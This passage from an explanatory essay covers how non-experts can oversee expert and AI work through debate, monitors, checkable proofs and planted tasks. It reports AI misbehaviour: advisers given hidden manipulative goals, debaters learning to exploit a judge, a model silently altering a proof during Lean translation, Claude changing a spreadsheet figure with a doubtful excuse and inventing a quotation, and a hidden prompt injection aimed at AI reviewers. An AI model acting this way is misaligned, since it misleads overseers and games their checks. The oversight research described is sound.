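meaning "is there an x that makes H say yes whatever the opponent replies?" Each further exchange adds another pair of symbols. When the number of statements may also grow polynomially with the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. This class contains all the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns is one of them.

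The theorem assumes that both debaters always find the best move, however much computing that takes. It also assumes that H suits the problem and never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little of a debate the judge needs to read. One debater writes out a whole calculation, and the other points to a single step that doesn't follow from its inputs. If the calculation consists of s elementary logical operations, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. The log₂ s bits give the location of the disputed step, and the other three are its two inputs and its output. For a million operations, the total is about 23 bits. The result again assumes all-powerful debaters.

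The director can borrow the method by asking the second engineer for the first line he rejects in the eleven pages. If he says that the first engineer took the wrong strength for the timber from a published table, she can look at the table, but if his objection is that the joists show signs of old decay, she still can't tell which engineer is right. Irving and colleagues worry about this too. They imagine a judge who has to check one inference in a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics whose terms she doesn't know. She may be able to see that the conclusion follows from the premises without understanding either, but they admit that readers will probably find this uncomfortable. They also doubt whether debate can handle conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence, as a judgement about decay often does.

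### Mistakes that neither side can find

B could always name the wrong half because it had weighed every crate. Now suppose there are 1,024 crates and one false entry, but neither system knows which entry it is. B knows that the total is wrong only because it has seen the weight of the loaded lorry. When the director asks which half is wrong, B has to guess, and it has one chance in 1,024 of guessing correctly all ten times. If it guesses wrong even once, the search ends at a correct weight and A wins. B can offer the lorry's weight as its own argument, but A can reply that there must be a mistake somewhere in that measurement.

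Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report *Debate update* describes the obfuscated arguments problem, which they encountered when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument.

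Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct such an argument. The dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that this claim is true and supports his answer, then repeats the process many times. If his answer is wrong, he will then have enough false premises to defend it, without knowing which ones are false.

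They concluded that a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough to hold despite a few mistakes. This is a serious limit, because experts often know things for reasons they can't put into a short argument. An engineer with thirty years' experience may be right that a floor is unsafe and still lose the debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the mistake. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. The prover then picks a probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. In the crate dispute, B, the estimator, can give each entry a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being correct. A, the prover,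 doesn't know which entry is false either, so it can't show that any of these figures is too low. The estimator wins when neither side can find a flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator will win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power, but some honest provers lose as well. To be sure of winning, a prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. An argument that the crates weigh exactly 380 kilograms fails if one entry is wrong, while an argument that they weigh far less than the platform can carry could still hold with several wrong entries. The first preprint had an error in its main theorem, which the current version corrects with a new definition of stability. It is unclear how many of the arguments that supervisors care about are stable, though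 the safety margins engineers build in should help.

### Experiments with human judges

The measured benefit of debate depends heavily on what it is compared with. Some experiments compare judges who read a debate with judges who answer alone. Others compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer, possibly the wrong one, and the judge can ask questions. Still others compare judges' answers before and after a debate.

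In the early successes of debate, only the debaters could read the text in question. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate the answers to questions about a story. Human judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the debaters. After debates, human judges were right 88 per cent of the time and weaker models 76 per cent. With neither the story nor a debate, the figures were 60 and 48 per cent. But the debaters could quote from the story, so part of this improvement must come from the judges seeing pieces of the text.

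Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also tested AI judges on tasks with no hidden text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly on those tasks. They are closer to the museum's case, because the director can read the engineer's whole report but lacks the training to assess it.

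*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on factual claims about COVID-19, using judges who may start out with wrong beliefs. Among judges whose beliefs matched the scientific consensus, 8.6 per cent of debates moved the judge from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 22.9 per cent of consultancies. Counting only sessions that began with a right answer, the figures were about 13 per cent for debate and 36 per cent for consultancy. The benefits of debate were smaller for judges who were sceptical of the consensus, although it did reduce their overconfidence.

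In the larger study, Carro and colleagues tested 507 human judges on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They chose the judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the subject. Each judge picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after the debate. In the consultancy group it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

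The improvement is real but modest, since random guessing would have been right half the time. The debate group finished nine points ahead of the consultancy group, but it had started ten points behind and so had more room to improve, which makes the comparison less clear.

Combining judges' votes improved accuracy more than having judges discuss the debate. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes in groups of judges, giving confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. In a separate condition, judges discussed the debate in small groups, and their accuracy stayed almost unchanged at about 62 per cent. Confident judges were also right more often. Of all the judges who had read debates on the question they were answering, 61.3 per cent were right, compared with 75 per cent of the roughly one quarter who put their confidence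 at 85 or more out of 100.

AI judges gained less. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5. The stronger models already answered most questions correctly, so a debate had more chances to mislead them than to help. A supervisor who wants to save time by having a cheap model judge the debate should first test that model on questions with known answers.

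This matters more when debaters are trained, because debaters rewarded for winning will learn whatever tactics win. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters to argue before a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's errors.

### A persuasive adviser without an opponent

Most people who consult an AI system hear only one side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive that side can be, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters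 helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000, but the AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than they did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them their earlier conversations and what the AI would have said in their place. The limit also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more such claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the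 persuader had lied or made things up.

These were questions of policy, so the results don't show that an AI system can talk people into a false answer as easily as a true one. But they show that Goldman's weaker signs, quick and smooth replies, are useless for judging AI systems, which always reply that way. Dialectical superiority may also be a less reliable sign of expertise in these systems, since one that makes 37 claims in a conversation will rarely leave an objection unanswered.

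The AI systems' influence also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. That is little help to a director who has to decide within days. In another experiment, people decided straight after a conversation how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, and those who had talked to an AI system gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

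A debate between two copies of the same system should cancel much of this advantage, because both can write equally fast, but a debate between the museum's engineer and an AI agent would not. To compare the engineer and the agent, the director should have both reply in writing, with the same word limit and deadline.

When there is no opponent, a third party can watch the conversation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people four decisions to make with an AI adviser, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in. For each participant, two of the four advisers had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI model that read the conversation and sent them private warnings but could not block anything. Advisers with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4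 per cent with one, even though the warden was a weaker model than the adviser.

The warden also made people distrust good advice, reducing the share of appropriate decisions by 8.6 percentage points when advisers were honest. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden does more good than harm only when over about a fifth of advisers are manipulative, because 35.0 × 0.2 is roughly 8.6 × 0.8. It would be worth having even if far fewer advisers were manipulative when one bad decision could be disastrous, such as giving an agent access to all the museum's files. The effect was weakest in the hiring decision, the one most like choosing an expert, where the 19-point reduction was not statistically significant. Since nobody had trained the advisers to get past the warden, the results may overstate how well it works.

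### Questions a non-expert can ask

Before the engineers hear each other, the director can ask each of them to write down exactly what he is claiming. In an early test by Irving and colleagues, an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing six pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple program, which had to identify the digit. The honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4 per cent when he didn't. A written claim stops an engineer from changing his position unnoticed, though it doesn't make the claim any more likely to be right.

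The director can then ask each engineer where the other's first mistake is. If the answer is precise, she can look it up or put it to a third engineer as one narrow question. An engineer who can't point to a specific mistake may be bluffing, or he may have good reasons to think the conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument fails. She can ask for those reasons, but she shouldn't treat his failure to find the mistake as proof that there isn't one.

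Experts under questioning often use vague words to avoid being caught in an error. Barnes and Christiano address this by saving a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement and later asking that copy what it meant, without revealing which point is now in dispute. The director can do something similar with an AI agent by opening several copies of the same conversation and asking each one a different question about the report. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong or the original statement had no clear meaning. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the statement is right, because a system can make the same mistake every time. The director can ask a human engineer for written definitions at the start.

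It also helps to ask how sure the expert is of each step, and how many steps could be wrong before the conclusion fails. If a conclusion needs twenty independent steps and each is 98 per cent certain, the chance that they are all right is about 67 per cent. An engineer who is 99 per cent sure of such a conclusion should be able to explain why, perhaps by pointing to a safety margin that would absorb several errors. But these numbers are the engineer's own estimates, and the director can't tell from the conversation whether the engineer is well calibrated.

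The most useful thing she can ask each engineer may be what she should expect to see if they are right. They could agree on a safe test load, say one tonne of sandbags, and each write down how far the floor will sag under it. If one predicts three millimetres and the other predicts nine, she can settle the disagreement with a ruler. The result will show her whose calculation describes this floor better, though it won't prove that the floor can carry four tonnes.

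## Checking the work itself

The director could learn from the sandbags whose prediction fits the floor, but not whether the eleven pages are correct. For some kinds of work, someone who could never have produced the answer can check it in seconds. Socrates and Critias agreed that nobody could check a doctor's words and treatments without knowing medicine, but the equivalent claim about these kinds of work is false.

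Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that if someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and publishes only the result, finding the two primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Wei gives the more familiar example of sudoku in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A person who has never solved a sudoku can still check a finished one by looking for repeated digits.

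### Freivalds' test

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a test that shows how little a checker may need to know. It checks the multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. To multiply two matrices A and B, a computer pairs each row of A with each column of B, multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. If both tables have n rows and n columns, the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications, which is a trillion when n is 10,000. Suppose a contractor delivers a table C and says it equals AB.

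The checker tosses a coin n times to make a column r of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and sees whether this equals C times r:

A(Br) = Cr.

If C is correct, the two sides always match. She multiplies tables only by single columns, never by other whole tables, so the test takes at most 3n² multiplications.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The contractor's C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last number should be 50. The four possible columns r are equally likely.

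| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Misses the error |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Misses the error |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Catches the error |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Catches the error |

The test does at least this well on tables of any size. Let D be AB − C, the table of errors, and suppose its entry d in row i and column j is not zero. The test can miss the error only if row i of D, multiplied by r, is zero. That product is d × rⱼ plus an amount that depends on the other coin tosses. Whatever that amount is, rⱼ = 0 and rⱼ = 1 give different totals, so at most one of them gives zero. Each trial therefore catches a wrong table with probability at least one half, and the chance that 20 trials all miss it is at most 1 in 1,048,576. For n = 10,000, the 20 trials take about 6 billion multiplications, less than 1 per cent of the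 trillion.

Recalculating a few entries of C would be a much worse check than Freivalds' test. If one of the 100 million entries is wrong, a checker who recalculates 1,000 of them at random has one chance in 100,000 of finding it. Each trial of Freivalds' test adds up about half the columns of C, so a few trials will usually catch the error.

The checker doesn't need to know who produced C, how, or whether they were honest. She only has to keep her coin tosses secret until the contractor has delivered C, since someone who knew r in advance could construct a wrong C that passes. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) lists a result claimed in a batch of AI-written mathematics, a new method for multiplying matrices in about n^(9/4) steps. Anyone could use Freivalds' test to check a product from that method without understanding the method. The test would not show that the method always works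 or that it is as fast as its manuscript claims, because those are general claims that need a proof.

Freivalds' checker has an exact specification, that C must equal AB, and a quick way to test it. The museum director has neither, because "the floor will hold" doesn't specify how many visitors the floor must support around the bronze or for how many decades, and the most direct test is to install the four-tonne bronze.

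### How far the gap extends

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, thinks that evaluating work is generally easier than generating it, and that this matters a great deal for the risks of AI. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks people overestimate how general the rule is. He thinks the intuition comes from problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. Outside NP, the rule can fail. For example, a programmer can easily write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

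Christiano replies that a customer doesn't have to assess every program she might receive. If she asks for a program that stops and can't tell whether the one she gets will, she can reject it and ask for another.

Wentworth's more practical objection is that the customer doesn't know to look for some flaws. Suppose he commissions part of an app and gets back a large amount of code. He wants the code to work and have no security holes. He could in principle write both requirements in a formal language and have a program check them, but he thinks that would take at least as much work as writing the code, even if he understood exactly what he wanted. Good code should also be easy for the next programmer to understand and change, but a buyer who has never maintained a program may not think to ask for that.

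Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but which a layperson can check quickly. A layperson can see whether the photographs load, just as Aristotle's householder can see whether his chimney smokes, but she can't see whether a stranger could read her password.

Christiano accepts that checking is not always easier than doing. Another participant, who shares his view, stresses that the claim is only about which is easier, and doesn't imply that checking is easy. A refrigerator may have unnoticed faults, but this participant doesn't much care about them unless building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

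They are probably right that checking work is easier than doing it, but a non-expert supervisor needs checking to be easy enough for her to do. If designing a floor takes ten years of training and checking the design takes five, the director still can't check it without those five years. Asking for another version also works only if she realises that she can't assess the first one. The buyer of an app with a security hole doesn't realise this, because the app works.

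Checking work is easier when someone else looks for the errors. The AI researcher Jan Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a program, but that if a second AI model points out a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it. Leike is describing people who can read code. A supervisor who can't would need the second model to show her the bug in action, for instance by logging in to her account without the password.

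A few experts can also write a specification once for everybody else, since applying one may take much less expertise than writing it. Building inspectors, for example, apply safety margins that they could not have worked out themselves. Mathematicians have taken this approach furthest, because they can state many of their questions exactly.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a program can check whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the program finds no fault, a reader can accept the theorem without following the proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on noze's company blog, describes this as moving trust from the producer to the checker.

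This is a large gain, because reading a research proof takes a specialist. In February 2026 OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof, and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

A Lean proof can still mislead. The noze post warns that an author can add new axioms (assumptions that Lean accepts without proof) or use the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to treat an unproved step as proved. Someone with no mathematics can check for both with a single Lean command that lists the assumptions behind a theorem. It is harder to check that the formal statement is the one people care about, because somebody has to translate it from ordinary mathematical language and a mistranslation produces no error message.

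Suppose the director wants a proof that the floor will carry the bronze wherever she puts it, but a careless translator might write only that it will carry the bronze somewhere. Lean could accept a correct proof of that statement even if the only safe place is directly over a wall. She could catch this mistake herself if someone read the formal statement back to her in plain English. In advanced mathematics, however, people need specialist training even to know what the statement should mean.

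On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved half of the Yang–Mills problem by proving that the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces have a sound mathematical basis. The Lean version of the proof has about a million lines. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, and declared itself satisfied on 10 November. They said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. They didn't have to follow the argument because a computer had checked it, but it still took experts to confirm what the argument had proved.

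### What mathematicians found in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An independent panel of mathematicians advised on the release but did not endorse the results. In late November 2026, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof.

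OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

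Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about those without a Lean check. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Three withdrawals out of 722 can't be treated as an error rate, because people have read so few of the manuscripts closely. The mathematicians Infobae cites think understanding them all could take months or years.

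One of the manuscripts that does have a Lean proof concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are too hard to approximate better than known methods already do. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that he was "pretty sure" the proof was right, though nobody appeared to understand it yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for many years, found the manuscript impossible to read without help from AI and many of its citations irrelevant. An expert who received such a paper from a stranger would have good reason to throw it away. The proof is probably correct but looks incompetent because it is so badly written, the reverse of the orator in Plato's *Gorgias*, who seemed competent because he spoke well. Someone who knew only that the proof had passed the Lean check would have judged it more accurately than someone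 who knew only how it read.

However, passing the check doesn't mean that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example from school algebra in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a proof that wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. (At x = 0 the factorised version gives −1, but the original gives 1.) The model returned a valid Lean proof because it had replaced the wrong factors with the right ones, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean confirms that the theorem is true, but the argument the user wanted to check is still wrong.

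Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the proof that OpenAI had announced in September for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. At one step, the paper bounds a quantity with four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the Lean code needs five and so proves something weaker. They say the Lean code gives no assurance that the paper is right, but they don't claim that it is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to anyone who takes a single step from the paper and uses it elsewhere.

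Experts also notice faults that no proof checker tests for, such as a lack of originality. In August 2026 Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI paper used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the problems involved for at least a decade. Anyone could have made a similar mistake in October 2025, when an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems that a mathematics website listed as "open". According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The model had found solutions that others had already published.

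### Code that passes its tests

Programmers test code by running it on cases where they know what should happen. A non-expert can see whether the code passes, which could help her supervise software work without much training, but somebody has to write the tests, and they may be faulty.

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of how well AI models write code. It contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent changes the code to solve a problem and succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests. Software developers screened the problems for unfair tests before OpenAI released the collection in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of these (59.4 per cent) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required details missing from the problem description. The share is probably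 lower among problems that models usually solved, but those 82 alone make up 16 per cent of the collection.

A non-expert would have blamed the agent for a failed test, but an expert could compare the test with the problem description and see that the test was at fault. The audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data.

Tests can also pass code that an expert would reject, and a non-expert would see only that it passed. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project will accept, to review AI-written code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They would have rejected about half of it, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers reject good human-written code. Some changes broke other parts of the program or didn't properly solve the problem, and others were too badly written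 for anyone to want to maintain them.

The agents might have done better if they had been able to revise their work in response to the maintainers' comments, as a human programmer would. But a supervisor who relies only on the tests has no such comments to pass on.

### Work with no agreed test

For most research and analysis, nobody has written a set of tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

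A non-expert would have seen working code and a completed piece of research. The original authors judged whether the research was good, which no program can determine. Two cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers who have already answered a question their own way may be hard to please. Still, the agents succeeded at the part of the job that is easiest to check and failed at the part that required an expert to judge.

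Even an error that a layperson could find may come with an excuse that only an expert can assess. Grossman and Hsu (2026), in *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, gave Claude five business problems for which they already had correct spreadsheets. Its models were excellent, but it changed one of the about 100 figures in the longest problem. The change affected only the sixth significant digit of the answer. When they asked why, Claude replied that the change was meant to make the calculation more numerically stable. Grossman, an expert in optimisation, didn't believe this, but thought someone without his training might "nod their head and think they learned something".

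A supervisor can compare the figures in a spreadsheet with those in the original document without understanding optimisation. She would find the altered figure and could insist that the agent restore it and rerun the calculation, whatever she thought of the excuse. Claude also gave Grossman and Hsu an invented quotation attributed to a technology website, and they exposed it with a simple search.

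A supervisor can check much expert work in this way where it refers to something outside itself. The director can compare the dimensions in the engineer's report with the drawings, and see whether the report's sources exist. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found that about one in 277 papers from early 2026 cited a publication that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. A single invented reference is a good reason to distrust the rest of a report, but a clean list of references is much weaker evidence in its favour, because nearly all papers, including many bad ones, have one.

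### Spot checks and planted tasks

The director can have an engineer check a random sample of the steps in a single report, just as she had one check a random sample of an agent's reports. This exposes careless workers well, but it is weak evidence that a particular piece of work is sound. If an engineer makes a mistake in one step out of ten, a second engineer who checks 20 random steps has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.9²⁰). But if a calculation of 200 steps contains a single fatal mistake, an engineer who checks 20 of them at random has only a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

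She can improve the odds by aiming some of the checks at the steps where a mistake would do the most damage. She can ask the second engineer which five numbers matter most to the conclusion, then have him check all five along with other steps she picks at random. She should pick the random steps only after the first engineer has delivered the report, for the same reason that Freivalds' checker keeps her coin tosses secret.

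If the director uses an AI model to check the engineer's report, the report may contain instructions to the model. Retraction Watch describes a scientific manuscript in which somebody had hidden a sentence telling AI reviewers to give it a good review. The type was tiny and matched the colour of the graph around it, so a human reader would hardly notice it. The director could ask for the report as plain text, which makes hidden sentences visible, and read it all before giving it to the model.

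She can also mix tasks whose answers she already knows in with the real ones. The museum's archive may contain drawings of floors that engineers later tested or opened up, and she can send ten of these to an agent along with ninety new ones. She can then compare the agent's ten conclusions with what the engineers found, without having to understand its reasoning. The planted tasks must look like the others and be about as difficult, so that the agent can't recognise them as tests, and their answers must not be public, so that it can't answer from memory.

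Planted mistakes can test a reviewer in the same way. In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026), Glickenstein proposes something similar for students, exams that ask them to find the flaw in a bad proof. Suppose the director pays an engineer to insert 20 errors into a set of reports, then gives the reports to a reviewer who doesn't know where the errors are. If the reviewer finds 15 of the 20, he seems to catch about three quarters of errors. If he also finds 9 genuine errors, the reports probably contained about 12 genuine errors (9 ÷ 0.75), so about 3 remain. The director also lacked this catch rate when a reviewer's corrections were hiding an agent's mistakes.

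The estimate is rough. With only 20 planted errors, the reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from a half to nine tenths, which would leave between one and nine genuine errors in the reports. The estimate will also be too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to find than real ones, as they often are. A wrong sign is easier to insert than a wrong assumption about the decay of old timber, and the engineer who plants the errors can't plant a kind of mistake that he wouldn't recognise himself.

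The director can set some traps without an expert's help. She knows what the bronze weighs, so she can give the agent one document that lists it at four tonnes and another that lists it at five. A careful engineer would ask which figure is right. If the agent picks one without mentioning the other, she has found a fault in its work, and she can send it the correct weight before it starts again.

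## Paying or rewarding someone whose work you cannot judge

Checks and traps can catch bad work after the engineer has delivered it. The director could also arrange the engineer's pay so that he has less reason to do bad work. If he sells steel reinforcement as well as advice, he earns a small fee for saying the floor will hold, and that fee plus the profit on the steel for saying it won't. A reinforced floor will hold the bronze whether or not it needed reinforcing, so the director would never find out that he had misled her.

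### What a customer never finds out

Economists call a service a credence good when buyers may not know, even afterwards, whether they bought what they needed. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, adding to Phillip Nelson's earlier classification of search and experience goods. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it beforehand, but they can judge an experience good, such as wine, only by consuming it.

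A car repair can have some features that the customer can judge beforehand, some that she can judge only afterward, and some that she can't judge even then. A driver with squealing brakes can compare garages' hourly rates before she chooses one. After the repair, she will learn whether the new brakes stop the car. But new brakes work just as well on a car that didn't need them, so she can't tell from driving whether the old ones were worn out.

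The garage can cheat her by doing too little to solve the problem (undertreatment), doing more than necessary (overtreatment), or doing a cheap repair and billing for an expensive one (overcharging). Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that only undertreatment leaves the customer with a car that doesn't work. If the car works, she can't tell whether she got the right repair or an unnecessarily large one.

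### When honest service pays

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's survey focuses on two protections. Under liability, the seller must provide a treatment good enough to solve the problem. Under verifiability, the customer can tell which treatment she received, though not whether she needed it. A driver who asks the mechanic to put the old parts in her boot is trying to make the repair verifiable.

Suppose a garage gets paid only if the car works, and the driver can't see what it did. The garage makes the most money by doing the smallest repair that works and billing for the largest. It has no reason to fit unnecessary parts, because it can bill for them without buying them. If the driver asks for the old parts, the garage can no longer bill her for work it didn't do, but it may replace good parts if the larger repair is more profitable.

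Prices can remove that temptation. Suppose a minor repair costs the garage £20 and a major one £60. The major repair fixes either kind of fault, both kinds are equally likely, and a working car is worth £100 to the driver. She can verify which repair was done, but the garage isn't liable if it fails. Each price list below would cost her £50 on average if the garage were honest.

| Price of minor and major repair | Garage's profit on each | Most profitable policy | Driver's average gain |
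|---|---|---|---|
| £30 and £70 | £10 and £10 | Either, so it can afford to be honest | £50 |
| £40 and £60 | £20 and £0 | Always do the minor repair | £10 |
| £20 and £80 | £0 and £20 | Always do the major repair | £20 |

The driver can't diagnose her car, but if she knows the garage's costs, she can work out which repair it would rather sell. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that drivers who do this will choose garages that make the same profit on both repairs, and that competition will then force every garage to price this way. The driver also gets the right repair if the garage is liable for fixing the problem but she can't verify which repair it did. She expects to pay the higher price whichever repair it does, so she compares garages on that price alone, and the garage saves money by doing only what the car needs.

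For this result, Dulleck and Kerschbamer also assume that customers are alike, that they stay with the same garage after the diagnosis, and that a garage will be honest if it earns the same either way. They admit that knowing the seller's costs is a very strong assumption. They say that repair shops that set standard times for each job and charge one hourly rate may be evidence of equal markups.

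The museum director could equalize the markups by paying the engineer the same amount whatever he concludes and buying any steel from somebody else. The engineer would then gain nothing by condemning a sound floor, but he would also have no financial reason to take more care over the calculation. The basic model omits this problem because its experts always diagnose correctly. Equal markups can make an expert more honest without making him more competent. Liability can also address incompetence, since a bad garage has to pay for its failures.

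### Liability and verifiability in the laboratory

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested these predictions on 936 students. Groups of four buyers and four sellers played for 16 rounds, with costs and benefits in the same proportions as in the table above. Anyone who didn't trade received a small fixed sum. The researchers created 16 versions of the market by switching four conditions on or off. The conditions were liability, verifiability, whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and whether buyers could choose among sellers.

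In the simplest markets, a computer paired buyers and sellers at random, and buyers couldn't recognise the sellers. Theory predicted that no pairs would trade without protection and that all would trade with either kind of protection. But only liability made a significant difference. Without liability, about half the pairs traded and the market achieved less than 20 per cent of the possible gains. With it, both figures were above 80 per cent.

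Verifiability failed because few sellers set equal markups. Most set prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable. The undertreatment rate was 60 per cent with verifiability, compared with 53 per cent when buyers had no protection. Even without protection, 27 per cent of sellers provided the right treatment in every round.

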